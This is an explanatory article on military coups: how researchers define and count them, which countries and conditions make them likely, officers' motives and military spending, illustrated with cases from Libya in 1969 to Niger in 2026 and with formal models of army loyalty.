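# When Armed Forces Seize Power or Resist Political Control, and What Military AI Could Change

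## What counts as military intervention, and how common is it?

Civil–military relations is the branch of political science that studies how governments and armed forces deal with one another. Much of it grows out of what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: a state that wants protection has to train, arm and organize a force, and a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Most armed forces obey most of the time. When they do not, their conduct ranges from pressuring a minister over a budget to arresting the president, and "military intervention" is a loose name for the whole range. Researchers who count interventions have to decide which of these acts to include, and they draw the line in different places.

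### Coups and their neighbours

The best-studied form is the *coup*, an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. This definition follows *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, whose list of coups is among the most used in the field. In a clear case from Libya in 1969, a barely known army captain, Muammar al-Gaddafi, and other low-ranking officers overthrew the monarchy, as Tanja Eschenauer-Engler recounts in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (2023).

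The plotters have to come from inside the state, though foreigners may help them. Powell and Thyne count Iran in 1953 because Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq, even though they would probably have failed without the CIA. They exclude the fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 because the Tanzanian army overthrew him. The plotters can also be civilians. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Soldiers often get involved only after civilians have begun a coup, and their response determines whether it succeeds, so a list restricted to military plotters would overrepresent successful coups. A coup does not have to involve bloodshed, and most don't.

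In a *self-coup*, a sitting leader tries illegally to extend or keep his power, often with military help. Khaled el-Azm became premier of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne treat his later attempt to gain powers beyond the constitution as a self-coup and exclude it, along with 52 similar events.

A *mutiny* is collective disobedience by soldiers against their superiors, and it need not aim to take power. Powell and Thyne give the example of a handful of Nepalese policemen who revolted against their officers over bad food rations but never challenged the prime minister. *Defection* is the refusal of soldiers to defend a ruler, whether they stand aside, desert or change sides. In 2011, Tunisia's military abandoned the regime during mass protests and joined the opposition.

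*Civilian control* means that political authorities, not officers, have the final say on policy, including military policy. The absence of coups is poor evidence of civilian control. In 1959, military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's president, Arturo Frondizi, to resign. This was not a coup, because Frondizi stayed in office, but officers had decided who could serve in his government.

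A single event can move from one of these categories to another. *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report, gives a chronology of how this happened in Madagascar within a week in October 2025. On 11 October, parts of an army unit called CAPSAT defected from the government and joined youth-led protests over water and power cuts. President Andry Rajoelina left the country. On 14 October, CAPSAT announced that it was taking control of the armed forces and the state, and three days later one of its leaders, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, was sworn in as interim president. Between the defection and the oath, the National Assembly began impeachment proceedings and the High Constitutional Court declared a power vacuum. The new authorities have since cited these steps to argue that the transfer was legal, but the African Union disagreed and suspended the country.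 People with a stake in the outcome will dispute whether a takeover meets the "illegal" part of the definition, and they can usually cite a court ruling or a parliamentary vote to support their case.

### Finer's scale

Coup lists record whether an event happened, but interventions also differ in how far the military goes. *The Man on Horseback* (1962), by the British political scientist Samuel Finer, sets out four levels. At the lowest, *influence*, officers try to persuade the government by the same legitimate means as any other department. At the next, *pressure* or *blackmail*, they threaten a sanction if they do not get their way, such as refusing to defend the government in a crisis. At the third, *displacement*, they replace one civilian government with another. At the highest, *supplantment*, they remove civilians from power and rule the country themselves.

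Madagascar has experienced both upper levels of intervention. In 2009 the military forced President Marc Ravalomanana to resign and installed Rajoelina, a civilian; in 2025 a colonel took the presidency. Argentina in 1959 is a case of blackmail. Thailand in 2008 is harder to classify. During huge protests, General Anupong "bluntly" advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne regard this as perfectly legal political pressure, but advice to resign can sound like a threat when it comes from the army's commander.

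Coup lists cover roughly the upper half of this scale, which limits what we can infer from them. A country may go decades without a coup because its officers accept civilian authority, or because its politicians have learned to avoid one by giving the officers what they want, and the lists don't distinguish between the two cases.

### Two lists, two totals

Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 candidate events. After matching duplicates, they had 1,259 alleged coups, which they checked against newspaper archives and other records, keeping 450. Among the discarded events, 171 had no evidence that anything had happened, 167 involved no overt move against the executive, and 153 were fighting by rebels. Seven cases that the earlier lists had missed brought the total to 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts, the Americas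 145 and Europe 12.

They deliberately exclude plots and rumours, which are hard to verify and which governments have reasons to invent, since a foiled conspiracy justifies arrests and emergency rule. In October 2000, for example, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had yet tried to seize power, and it is unclear whether anybody would have.

An attempt counts as successful if the plotters, or people acting for them, hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing, but rejected this test because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. For example, the officers who took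 power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and barred members of the military from standing. Their coup counts as successful under the seven-day rule, but it is unclear whether it would under the alternative test.

The second large list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, also includes conspiracies that never became attempts. Its February 2026 version lists 1,161 events. The closest comparison is a tally of Powell and Thyne's data up to 2024, which has 491 attempts. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups and self-coups, reports that 245 of them succeeded.

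| | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–2024 | 1945 to early 2026 |
| Successful ("realised") | 245 | 472 |
| Failed attempts | 246 | 408 |
| Conspiracies | excluded | 281 |
| Total | 491 | 1,161 |

Conspiracies explain less than half of the gap. Without them the Cline Center still has 880 events, and it lists nearly twice as many successful coups as Powell and Thyne. Its data also start five years earlier, which explains part of the rest. More of it comes from a broader view of who can stage a coup. The Cline Center includes rebels among the possible initiators and has a category for self-coups, or "auto-coups". It classifies the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup". Its version history shows that its researchers also added events after reviewing other people's lists, including 66 in 2025 from those that Powell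 and Thyne had discarded and another 47 in 2026 from Colpus, a dataset by Chin, Carter and Wright.

Which total to use depends on the question. The narrower list shows how often soldiers or other insiders openly try to remove a leader. Measuring how often elites conspire at all requires the wider list, though governments may have invented some of the conspiracies it includes. Coups are rare on the narrower count, with 491 attempts over some 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 4 per cent. About half of those attempts succeeded. These figures will change, as Powell and Thyne announced on 29 August 2026 that they would substantially revise their data within weeks.

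### Guinea-Bissau, November 2025

Guinea-Bissau has had five successful coups since independence in 1974. Some people doubt that the most recent takeover was a coup, which makes it a good test of the definition. The country voted on 23 November 2025. The opposition candidate, Fernando Dias da Costa, claimed victory before any official result, and President Umaro Sissoco Embaló's camp said it was confident of winning. According to UNDP, senior officers including the army chief of staff reportedly detained Embaló in the presidential palace on 26 November, a day before the official result was due. They also arrested the leading opposition figure, Domingos Simões Pereira, while Dias took refuge in the Nigerian embassy. Embaló called it a coup and left for Senegal, then the Republic of the Congo, then Morocco.

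The case appears to meet every criterion. State insiders acted openly and unlawfully against the sitting executive, and they were still in power long after the seventh day. According to Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, the officers said they were responding to a "destabilisation plan" and an attempt to rig the vote.

Embaló's opponents claimed that he had staged the takeover to stop publication of the results of an election he had lost, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has called the episode a "ceremonial coup", using quotation marks itself. If the claim were true, nobody was trying to unseat the president against his will, and the event would fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition and be closer to a self-coup. The timing gives the claim some support, as does the identity of the man who announced the takeover. A photograph in The Standard's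 *Africa coups* shows that he was Denis Incanha, head of the president's own military office. Embaló lost his office while the officers kept theirs, which is evidence against the claim, though a president who expected to lose the count anyway might have accepted that outcome. The evidence is equally consistent with collusion and with an ordinary coup by officers close to the palace.

Powell and Thyne's reason for the seven-day rule applies here too. Motives are nearly impossible to establish from outside, so coders go by what people visibly did. On that basis, Guinea-Bissau counts as a successful coup until somebody produces evidence of an agreement. In early February 2026 the Cline Center released a version of its data that labelled one event a "conspiracy", judging by its code, apparently the one in Guinea-Bissau. It withdrew the label a week later as a mistake.

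### Who leads coups

The officers in Bissau were senior, which is typical of coup leaders. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them, and civilians led only a small number. High-ranking officers are the largest group of leaders, but officers and soldiers of middle and low rank make up a substantial share.

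Rank matters because a general and a captain may want different things from a coup. Eschenauer-Engler compares Gaddafi's 1969 coup with one in Brazil the same year. In Brazil, the three military chiefs of staff pushed aside an ailing president, Artur da Costa e Silva, but did not want to end the military regime that he headed and they belonged to. Gaddafi and his fellow officers wanted to abolish the monarchy. Powell and Thyne's data list both as successful coups, so a study that uses only those data will treat them as the same kind of event.

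### The run since 2020

For Africa, allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts eleven successful military takeovers between 2020 and the end of 2025, in nine countries. Index on Censorship reports Powell's own list for 2021 to 2023, failures included. With Myanmar and the latest events added, the record looks like this (failed attempts are for Africa only):

- 2020: Mali (August).
- 2021: Myanmar (February), Chad (April), Mali again (May), Guinea (September), Sudan (October). Attempts failed in Niger and Sudan.
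- 2022: Burkina Faso twice (January and September). Attempts failed in Guinea-Bissau and in São Tomé and Príncipe.
- 2023: Niger (July), Gabon (August). An attempt failed in Sudan.
- 2025: Madagascar (October), Guinea-Bissau (November). An attempt failed in Benin (December).
- 2026: an attempt failed in Niger (August).

Chad, which Powell counts, is a doubtful entry on this short list. President Idriss Déby had just died when the generals put his son in charge, so they overrode the constitutional succession rather than unseating a sitting executive.

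Twelve successful coups in six years is about two a year. That is double the average of one a year in the decade before 2021, which Noon Post reports from Powell and Thyne's data. It is still far below the peak of the 1960s, when 1963 and 1966 each had twelve successful coups.

The last entry again raises the question of whether an event was a mutiny or a coup. On the night of 28 to 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niamey, Niger's capital, tried to seize the presidential palace, the airport and the state broadcaster, which went off the air for over an hour. The presidential guard retook the rebel-held airbase with help from the Russian paramilitary force Africa Corps, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*. The defence minister said soldiers had broken military regulations, detained their comrades and fired on sensitive sites, and the Russian ambassador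 called it a mutiny. State media blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The analyst Salah Ben Hammou called it an apparent attempt to seize power in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), and Powell and Thyne tentatively recorded it as a coup attempt the same day.

Their choice looks right, because soldiers with a grievance about pay or rations would have little reason to want control of a television station. But the soldiers' demands were still unknown days later, and the government had its own reasons to say "mutiny". General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who rules Niger, took power in the coup of 2023. Calling this a coup would suggest that part of his army wanted him gone, while "mutiny" suggests a breakdown of discipline in one barracks.

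## Which countries and moments are most prone to coups?

General Tchiani took power in Niger through a coup and faced an attempted one three years later. This sequence is common because coups cluster in a few countries. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper, tallies Powell and Thyne's data by country. Fifteen countries account for 194 attempts, or about two-fifths of the world total. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, Argentina had 20 over a similar period, and Sudan has had 17. Mexico had none under its long authoritarian government, and South Africa has had none since 1950.

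An explanation of coups therefore has to cover both why countries like Bolivia are more prone to them than countries like Mexico, and why officers who have tolerated a government for years move against it in a particular month.

### Background conditions and triggers

*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) defines coup risk by slow-moving features of a country, such as the strength of its institutions, and distinguishes it from triggers, the short-term crises that determine when a coup happens in a country already at risk. The paper compares coup risk to high cholesterol, which raises the long-term risk of a heart attack, and a trigger to the stressful event that brings one on. Officers everywhere have grievances, but these do not lead to coups in a country like the United States, where coup risk is low. A civil war can be both a source of risk and a trigger,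 since it may weaken a state for years and also set off a particular coup.

Belkin and Schofer built an index of coup risk from three background conditions. One is the strength of civil society, meaning unions, parties and associations that can resist a takeover. When Wolfgang Kapp's followers occupied the German Chancellery in 1920, workers' councils organised a general strike and Kapp had to flee the country. No worldwide count of such groups exists, so the index uses memberships in international non-governmental organisations as a stand-in. The other two conditions are the legitimacy of the political system, judged by how openly and regularly parties compete, and whether a successful coup happened in the past ten years.

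Belkin and Schofer used an index of coup risk to score 167 states between 1960 and 2000. The quarter of country-years with the lowest risk had 7 coups or attempts, and the quarter with the highest had 198. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index predicts coups, because Belkin and Schofer chose its components partly for their known correlation with coups.

### Which findings hold up

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups. Arbatli (2020), in *Armies in Politics*, reviewed almost seventy years of this work and concluded that only three predictors are consistently robust: past coups, poverty, and political instability or violence. Military regimes are especially vulnerable to further coups. Scholars disagree about which kind of instability or violence matters most. Colonial legacy, culture, ethnic division, resource wealth and economic crisis do not consistently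 predict coups in global samples.

Many findings about coups do not hold when the countries or years studied change. *The Predictability of Coups d'etat* (Jackman 1978) found that a dominant ethnic group made coups more likely in the new states of black Africa. *An Empirical Study of the Causes of Military Coups* (Kanchanasuwon 1988) found the opposite across 109 developing countries. Jackman's model accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in coups among his 30 countries, but that figure fell to 43 per cent when other researchers added six countries and seven years.

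The choice of control variables also affects the results, so a researcher can pick the combination that favours a preferred theory. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, tried to remove this freedom by running over three million regressions. They tested each of 66 proposed causes alongside a standard set of variables and every possible combination of up to three others, using monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

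They score each factor by the share of the distribution of its estimated effects that lies on one side of zero. A score of 0.5 means the effect is as likely to be positive as negative, and a score of 1 means its direction never changes. They call a factor robust if it scores above 0.9. They ran the analysis twice, first allowing for lasting differences between world regions and then for lasting differences between individual countries. The second analysis in effect compares each country with itself at other times.

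| Factor | Allowing for regional differences | Allowing for country differences |
|---|---|---|
| Any earlier coup | 0.997 | 0.678 |
| Government crises | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Growth in the previous year | 0.956 | 0.930 |
| Civil war | 0.869 | 0.962 |
| Interstate armed conflict | 0.864 | 0.844 |
| Shrinking economy (yes or no) | 0.765 | 0.731 |
| Income per head | 0.704 | 0.799 |
| Natural resource rents | 0.702 | 0.595 |
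| Ethnic division | 0.647 | not tested |
| Democracy (yes or no) | 0.616 | 0.526 |

Gassebner and colleagues' results agree with Arbatli's review on political instability, ethnic division and resource wealth, but seem to contradict it on the economy. Arbatli lists income as a robust predictor of coups but not economic crisis, while Gassebner and colleagues find that growth is a robust predictor and income is not.

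Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a crisis. The growth rate passes the test, but a yes-or-no measure of whether the economy shrank does not. This may mean that risk rises gradually as growth slows, without jumping when a recession begins.

The disagreement over income is harder to settle. Poverty may cause coups by producing strikes and government crises. If so, a regression that holds those constant will miss part of poverty's effect. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail their test and still matter.

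### The coup trap

The *coup trap* is the idea that one coup makes the next more likely. A coup may do this by showing other officers that it can be done and by making force a more acceptable way to change governments. It also tends to weaken the courts and legislatures that might block another coup. The winners may also face rival units that want power themselves.

A string of coups in one country doesn't prove that any of them caused the next. A country with a divided elite and weak courts would have many coups even if no coup made another more likely. To show that a coup trap exists, in which one coup leads to another, researchers have to separate the aftereffects of a coup from whatever made the country prone to coups in the first place.

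*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) is an influential study of coups in 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poverty may cause coups, but coups may also keep a country poor, so past coups could appear to lead directly to new ones when poverty was the link. Londregan and Poole therefore modelled coups and income together, letting each affect the other, and allowed for lasting differences between world regions. Even with these adjustments, a coup raised the likelihood of further coups. Low income also made coups much more likely, but they found little sign that coups slowed income growth.

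According to Gassebner and colleagues' summary of the study, a recent coup raised the risk of another, but having had one at some point in the past did not consistently do so. This pattern supports the idea that a coup itself makes another more likely, since the effect of a permanent national weakness would not fade with time. The evidence is not conclusive, because countries within the same region, such as Bolivia and Chile in South America, also differ from one another.

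The evidence is weaker when each country is compared only with itself over time, which is a stricter test. In that comparison, whether a country has ever had a coup no longer predicts new ones (the figure in the table falls from 0.997 to 0.678). Gassebner and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which can change only once in a country's history and so varies too little for the regressions to detect much. The time since the last coup remained statistically significant in most of their regressions. There is therefore reasonable evidence that the risk is higher in the years just after a coup, but little evidence that a coup several decades ago still raises it today.

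### Income and growth

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, preprint, July 2026) gives more recent figures. It uses the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021, with one observation per country per year.

| | No coup | Failed coup | Successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 9,925 | 463 | 376 |
| Average growth in real GDP per head | 1.9% | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| Average years since last change of regime | 16.9 | 11.5 | 5.7 |

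By these counts, 839 of 10,764 country-years had an attempt, or 7.8 per cent, and 45 per cent of those attempts succeeded. (The preprint's text also gives a rate of 6.8 per cent, which does not match its counts.) The 7.8 per cent rate is about twice the 4 per cent in Powell and Thyne's data, partly because it includes 198 failures that Baker and colleagues class as "conspiratorial". These are probably plots that never became open attempts. Without them, the rate is about 6 per cent, and 59 per cent of attempts succeeded.

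The growth figures cover only two-thirds of the country-years, and growth varies far more within each column than between columns, so many coups happened in years of strong growth. A coup can also damage the economy in the year it takes place, which would lower the average in the last column even if growth had no influence on the plotters.

To reduce this problem, Baker and colleagues relate coup attempts to conditions in the previous year, using a model in which potential plotters decide whether to join. Attempts are more common when growth is slow or income is low. For a country at the average risk of 7.8 per cent, their estimates imply that a fall in growth of ten percentage points would raise the risk to about 10 per cent, and that halving its income would have nearly the same effect. These increases are modest, given that a ten-point fall is a severe economic shock. Baker and colleagues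 found no clear sign that slow growth also makes a government less able to survive an attempt, though they had far fewer cases to test this.

All of these estimates are correlations, and both Baker and colleagues and Gassebner and colleagues say they have not identified causes. A government that is losing control may both mismanage the economy and be more likely to face a coup, and measuring growth a year earlier doesn't rule this out. However, a study by Kim (2016), which Gassebner and colleagues summarise, uses a statistical method designed to isolate changes in growth that politics did not cause, and it still finds that lower growth leads to more coups. This makes the case that low growth causes coups somewhat stronger than the correlations alone would suggest.

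### Threats from abroad and at home

The political scientist Michael Desch argued in *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) that foreign threats strengthen civilian control of the army, while domestic threats such as political instability weaken it. In his account, a foreign enemy turns the army's attention outward, unites politicians and gives them a reason to learn about defence. An insurgency or widespread unrest turns the army towards its own society and often divides the politicians who are supposed to supervise it.

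Desch therefore expected civilian control to be strongest where the external threat is high and the internal threat low, and weakest where the reverse is true. He expected less clear-cut results where both are high or both are low.

War and foreign threats could instead make coups more likely. Samuel Finer thought that war makes civilians dependent on their armed forces, which gives officers an opportunity to intervene. A serious foreign threat also requires a large and capable army, which worsens the guardianship dilemma.

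The evidence for the domestic half of Desch's theory is fairly good. Kanchanasuwon found that internal war made coups more likely in developing countries. Most studies in Gassebner and colleagues' summary that include civil war or civil conflict find the same. Civil war also passes their own test when they allow for differences between countries.

The evidence on foreign threats is mixed. In the same summary, Arbatli and Arbatli (2016) find fewer coup attempts in countries involved in disputes with other states, and Kim finds fewer during interstate wars, but Casper (2015) finds that international conflict raises the risk. Piplani and Talmadge (2015) may help explain the disagreement. They find no clear effect from simply being in an interstate conflict, but a lower risk of coups the longer the conflict lasts. In Gassebner and colleagues' own regressions, interstate conflict usually goes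 with fewer coups, as Desch would predict, but not consistently enough to count as robust.

The risk of a coup during a war may depend on how the war is going. Belkin and Schofer rated the statistical evidence linking external threat to coups as poor, but the evidence on participation in war and military defeat as good. In Russia, defeats at the front and economic chaos led to the military mutiny in Petrograd in March 1917, which ended with the fall of the tsar.

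Desch's theory, however, is about threats and civilian control of the military, which wars and coups measure only imperfectly. A country can face a serious threat for decades without fighting, and generals who never attempt a coup may still get their way on policy. These studies can therefore provide evidence for or against his theory, but they can't settle whether it is right.

### Why most years pass without a coup

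Even the countries most vulnerable to coups go through most years without a coup or attempt. Of the 1,369 country-years in the quarter that Belkin and Schofer's index rates as most dangerous, 1,195 (87 per cent) had neither. Guinea-Bissau had the third-highest average score in their data, yet it had only two coups or attempts in the 19 years they covered.

A small yearly risk adds up. If a country had a 13 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, independent of other years, it would have about a 75 per cent chance of at least one attempt in a decade. Of the 103 countries that spent at least a year in the highest-risk quarter, 70 had a coup or attempt between 1960 and 2000.

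This makes it much easier to say which countries are in danger than when a coup will happen. Belkin and Schofer tested their fullest model by counting any year with an estimated risk above 8 per cent as a prediction of a coup. The model predicted two-thirds of the coups, but 78 per cent of its predictions were false alarms. Many triggers are hard to observe, and no worldwide dataset records officers' private grievances.

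A country may also go without coups because its ruler has guarded against them well. When Belkin and Schofer wrote, neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years. Syria's rulers had kept their army in check through patronage, rival armed units and other methods, while French governments had no need to guard against theirs. A count of recent coups would rate the two countries alike, even though the danger in Syria would probably have returned if its rulers had relaxed these measures.

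Finally, plotters need a good chance of success before it makes sense to act. Gassebner and colleagues write the expected payoff of a coup as

E(U) = p × B + (1 − p) × C,

where p is the probability of success, B is the benefit of succeeding and C is the payoff from failure, which is negative because it may mean exile, prison or execution. A rational officer acts only if the result is better than leaving things as they are. Suppose that success is worth 10 to him, failure is worth −30 and doing nothing is worth 0. He should then move only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75 per cent. A poor country with weak institutions may go for years without offering such odds, until a government crisis briefly improves them.

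Gassebner and colleagues found that governments that repress their citizens are more prone to coups. The same reasoning would predict the opposite, because plotters against a harsh regime face worse punishment if they fail. Rulers who already fear for their position may be more likely to turn to repression, which would explain the finding even if the threat of punishment deters some officers.

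## What do officers gain or protect by intervening?

Officers who join a coup hope to gain something if it succeeds or fear losing something if they stay out of it. Studies of coups describe four broad motives, and many coups involve more than one.

*Corporate interests* are what the military wants as an institution: budget, autonomy, cohesion, status and survival. Ibrahim (2009), in *Guarding the State or Protecting the Economy?*, takes two main interests from Samuel Finer, which are defending the army's status and privileges and preserving its autonomy, including its say over its own budget.

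*Personal and factional grievances* belong to particular officers or cliques, who may want power, fear dismissal or resent a rival. In 1958 the civilian Iskandar Mirza and the army's leader, Ayub Khan, together overthrew Pakistan's prime minister. Less than a month later, Ayub removed Mirza. The army was already dominant by then, so Ayub's own ambition is the simplest explanation for the second coup.

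Officers may also act for a *class or ethnic group* outside the army. President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras came from a ranching family, but his social reforms and plan for a constitutional referendum turned the economic elite against him. According to a collection of essays on armies and business from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the elite initiated his removal and the army carried it out in June 2009. *Policy Change and Coups* (2015) offers statistical evidence for this kind of motive, finding that the risk of a coup rises considerably when a government makes a major policy change in a very unequal society. It attributes this to losing elite factions trying to limit their losses. Support for ethnic motives is weaker, at least in Pakistan, where Ibrahim notes that other scholars have almost universally contradicted ethnic explanations.

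Finally, officers may believe that the army is the *guardian of the nation* and has a duty to step in when politicians fail. Training and experience can strengthen or weaken this belief. The political scientist Samuel Huntington, for example, saw Pakistan's 1958 coups as the work of reforming officers who wanted to repair a faltering economy.

Ibrahim lists 21 explanations that scholars have given for Pakistan's coups. These explanations cover all four motives and include the army's institutional interests, personal power, counter-revolution against the proletariat and the fight against civilian corruption. Pakistan has had only five successful coups, far too few to show which explanation is right, so researchers have looked for evidence in larger samples.

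### Do corporate interests come first?

The best-known claim about the military's corporate interests comes from the political scientist Eric Nordlinger, who wrote in 1977 that the great majority of coups are "partly, primarily, or entirely motivated" by them (quoted in Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010, *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*). The claim is plausible because a coup needs many participants, and officers who disagree about politics, religion or economics still share an interest in the army's budget and in who controls promotions.

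But the word "partly" makes Nordlinger's claim hard to refute. Almost any government will have done something that officers dislike, such as cutting a budget, retiring a general or creating a new police force. If one such grievance is enough to make a coup partly corporate, nearly all coups will qualify. Martin Needler, whom Acemoglu and colleagues also quote, made the more specific claim in 1987 that defending the institution was usually the predominant motive among several, but that officers often saw the army's interests as complementary to those of the economic elite. If he was right, corporate and class motives will be hard to separate in a case like Honduras.

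William Thompson tested one implication of the corporate view in *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* (1980). A military government should know what the army wants and have good reason to provide it, so corporate grievances should be less common in coups against military governments than in coups against civilian ones. Thompson coded the apparent motives behind 229 military coups between 1946 and 1970 and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups worldwide. Only the Asian coups gave the hypothesis any real support, and that result may be due to chance because he tested several regions separately.

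This result counts against the idea that armies intervene because civilians, in particular, neglect them. It doesn't show that corporate motives are rare, since Thompson would have found no difference whether such motives lay behind a fifth of the coups in each group or four-fifths. One possible reason he found no difference is that a general who becomes president acquires new interests. He has to worry about rivals in uniform and may promote his friends over better officers, which gives officers still in barracks much the same complaints they would have had against a civilian.

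The sample also limits what the test can show. According to Powell and Thyne, Thompson had earlier defined a coup as the regular armed forces using or threatening force against the chief executive. That definition excludes attempts that civilians began, such as Mamadou Dia's in Senegal, although the army's motives for joining or opposing them matter just as much.

### Why stated motives are weak evidence

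Thompson had to rely on *apparent* motives because nobody can observe the real ones. Coup leaders usually explain themselves on the first day, when they are trying to win over the public, foreign governments and undecided army units. An officer who wants a larger budget has good reason to talk about corruption instead. General Pervez Musharraf cited the corruption and incompetence of Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif when he took power in Pakistan in 1999, but he would have had reason to say so whatever his motive.

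The complaint may also be true. In an essay featured in Journal of Democracy's *Why Do Militaries Launch Coups?*, Kennedy Ochieng' Opalo argues that Africa's recent coups owe more to democracy's failure to deliver than to fondness for military rule. This could explain why crowds sometimes cheer the soldiers. But many governments fail to deliver and never face a coup, so public discontent is better evidence that officers had an opportunity to seize power than of what they wanted from it.

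Officers who intervene together may also have different motives. A general may join to keep his post, a colonel because he despises the president, and a captain because he believes the official statement. The group's leader makes the televised announcement, and he may sincerely believe that the army's interests and the nation's are the same.

### Military spending

Military spending is better documented than officers' motives. If armies stage coups to increase their funding, coups should be more common when military spending is low, and spending should rise after a coup succeeds.

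The economist Gabriel Leon tested both predictions in 2014. The economics website Econlib (2016) reports his main figures, which cover 153 countries from 1963 to 1999. Coups were more likely when a country's military spending, as a share of GDP, was low relative to its own average. Leon estimated that, for the average country in an average five-year period, raising spending by one standard deviation would cut the probability of a coup from 18 to 8 per cent.

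Comparing each country with itself is important here because governments that fear their armies may spend more on them. Ibrahim cites research by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who found that African governments respond to a high risk of coups by raising military spending, while governments at much lower risk normally cut it. A simple comparison between countries could therefore make generous spending look dangerous. Collier and Hoeffler describe African armies as running protection rackets, in which governments pay the army not to overthrow them, according to Leon (2009), in *Soldiers or Bureaucrats?*

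For his second prediction, Leon compared successful coups with failed ones. Countries with either kind had plotters and probably had similar problems beforehand, so a later difference in military spending is more likely to result from the coup's success. Spending rose more after successful coups, but only among coups against non-democratic governments. Like Thompson's result, this fits poorly with the view that armies mainly seize power from elected civilians who have underfunded them.

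Bove and Nisticò (2014), in *Coups d'état and defense spending*, compared each of 40 countries that had experienced coups with a combination of other countries, weighted to resemble it before the coup. Their case studies similarly suggest that successful coups lead to a large increase in military spending as a share of the economy.

A rise in military spending after a coup is ambiguous evidence about why the coup happened. The new ruler has just shown other officers that a government can be overthrown, so he may raise their pay to protect himself, even if he seized power for other reasons. Such self-protection is a less likely explanation for the finding that military spending is low *before* coups.

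The failed coup in Turkey in July 2016 shows how hard it is to apply these averages to one event. Afterward, Leon told Econlib that Turkish military spending had fallen sharply as a share of GDP, a pattern he had seen in other countries where a coup followed a long calm. He also pointed to President Erdoğan's practice of appointing officers for loyalty over merit. A reader replied that the plotters were a small group aligned with the Gülen movement, a religious network, and did not represent the high command. If that is right, the budget may have had little to do with their decision, even though it fell when the theory would predict.

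### Why a government may be unable to buy obedience

Even if officers want money, a government's attempt to pay them to stay loyal can fail. Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model to show why.

Their model begins with a rich elite in power and a poorer majority that wants democracy. If the elite has no strong army, democracy arrives quickly. If it builds one for repression, it can pay the soldiers enough that they prefer not to revolt, or pay them less and risk a coup. Because of the guardianship dilemma, repression costs the elite more than the army's ordinary wages.

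The problem gets worse if repression fails and democracy arrives while the army is still strong. Citizens in the model don't need this army and will disband it as soon as they can, which takes one period. The soldiers know this. They can accept the wage on offer and become civilians next period, or attempt a coup now. Whoever attempts a coup forfeits the current wage, but success brings a military government that pays soldiers generously from then on. The soldiers stay loyal only if

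w ≥ γ × (m − d) × β / (1 − β),

where w is the wage that the new democracy offers now, γ is the probability that a coup succeeds, m is a soldier's income per period under military rule and d is his income per period as a civilian in a democracy. The weight β, between 0 and 1, measures how much he values income in the next period compared with income now. The last term, β / (1 − β), converts a yearly gain that starts next year and lasts for ever into its value today.

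Suppose a civilian earns 1 a year, a soldier under military rule earns 3, a coup has a 30 per cent chance of success and β is 0.9. The wage must then be at least 0.3 × 2 × 9 = 5.4. The democracy has to pay soldiers almost twice what a military government would, because it has only one year to compensate them for everything they are giving up.

If the soldiers believed the government would keep the army and pay the same wage every year, it could pay them much less, and 1.44 would be enough with these numbers. But they expect the voters to break such a promise once the army is too weak to punish them. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a deal could make both sides better off but one side can't guarantee its part. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, in their model, a new democracy always prefers to prevent a coup when it can afford to, so coups happen when it can't raise enough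 money.

A stronger army costs more to satisfy, since doubling γ doubles the wage in the formula. Oil or mineral wealth raises m, because soldiers who seize the state also seize its revenue. A foreign threat makes the army less costly to satisfy, because a democracy that needs soldiers for defence has its own reason to keep paying them, so they can believe its promises. Michael Desch argues that foreign threats strengthen civilian control, and the army's confidence in its future is a second mechanism by which they can do so.

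Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their model with Central America. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and remained a democracy. In Guatemala and El Salvador, armies that the elite had built for repression became strong enough to set up dictatorships of their own. The comparison fits the model but can't prove it, because these countries differed in other ways, including how polarised they were before the soldiers took over.

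Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that all soldiers care only about their wage, that their commander acts for all of them, and that military rule never ends once it begins. They acknowledge that real officers may care more about their own incomes or the defence budget than about privates' pay. A purely factional coup like Ayub's second one couldn't occur in their model, which has no factions.

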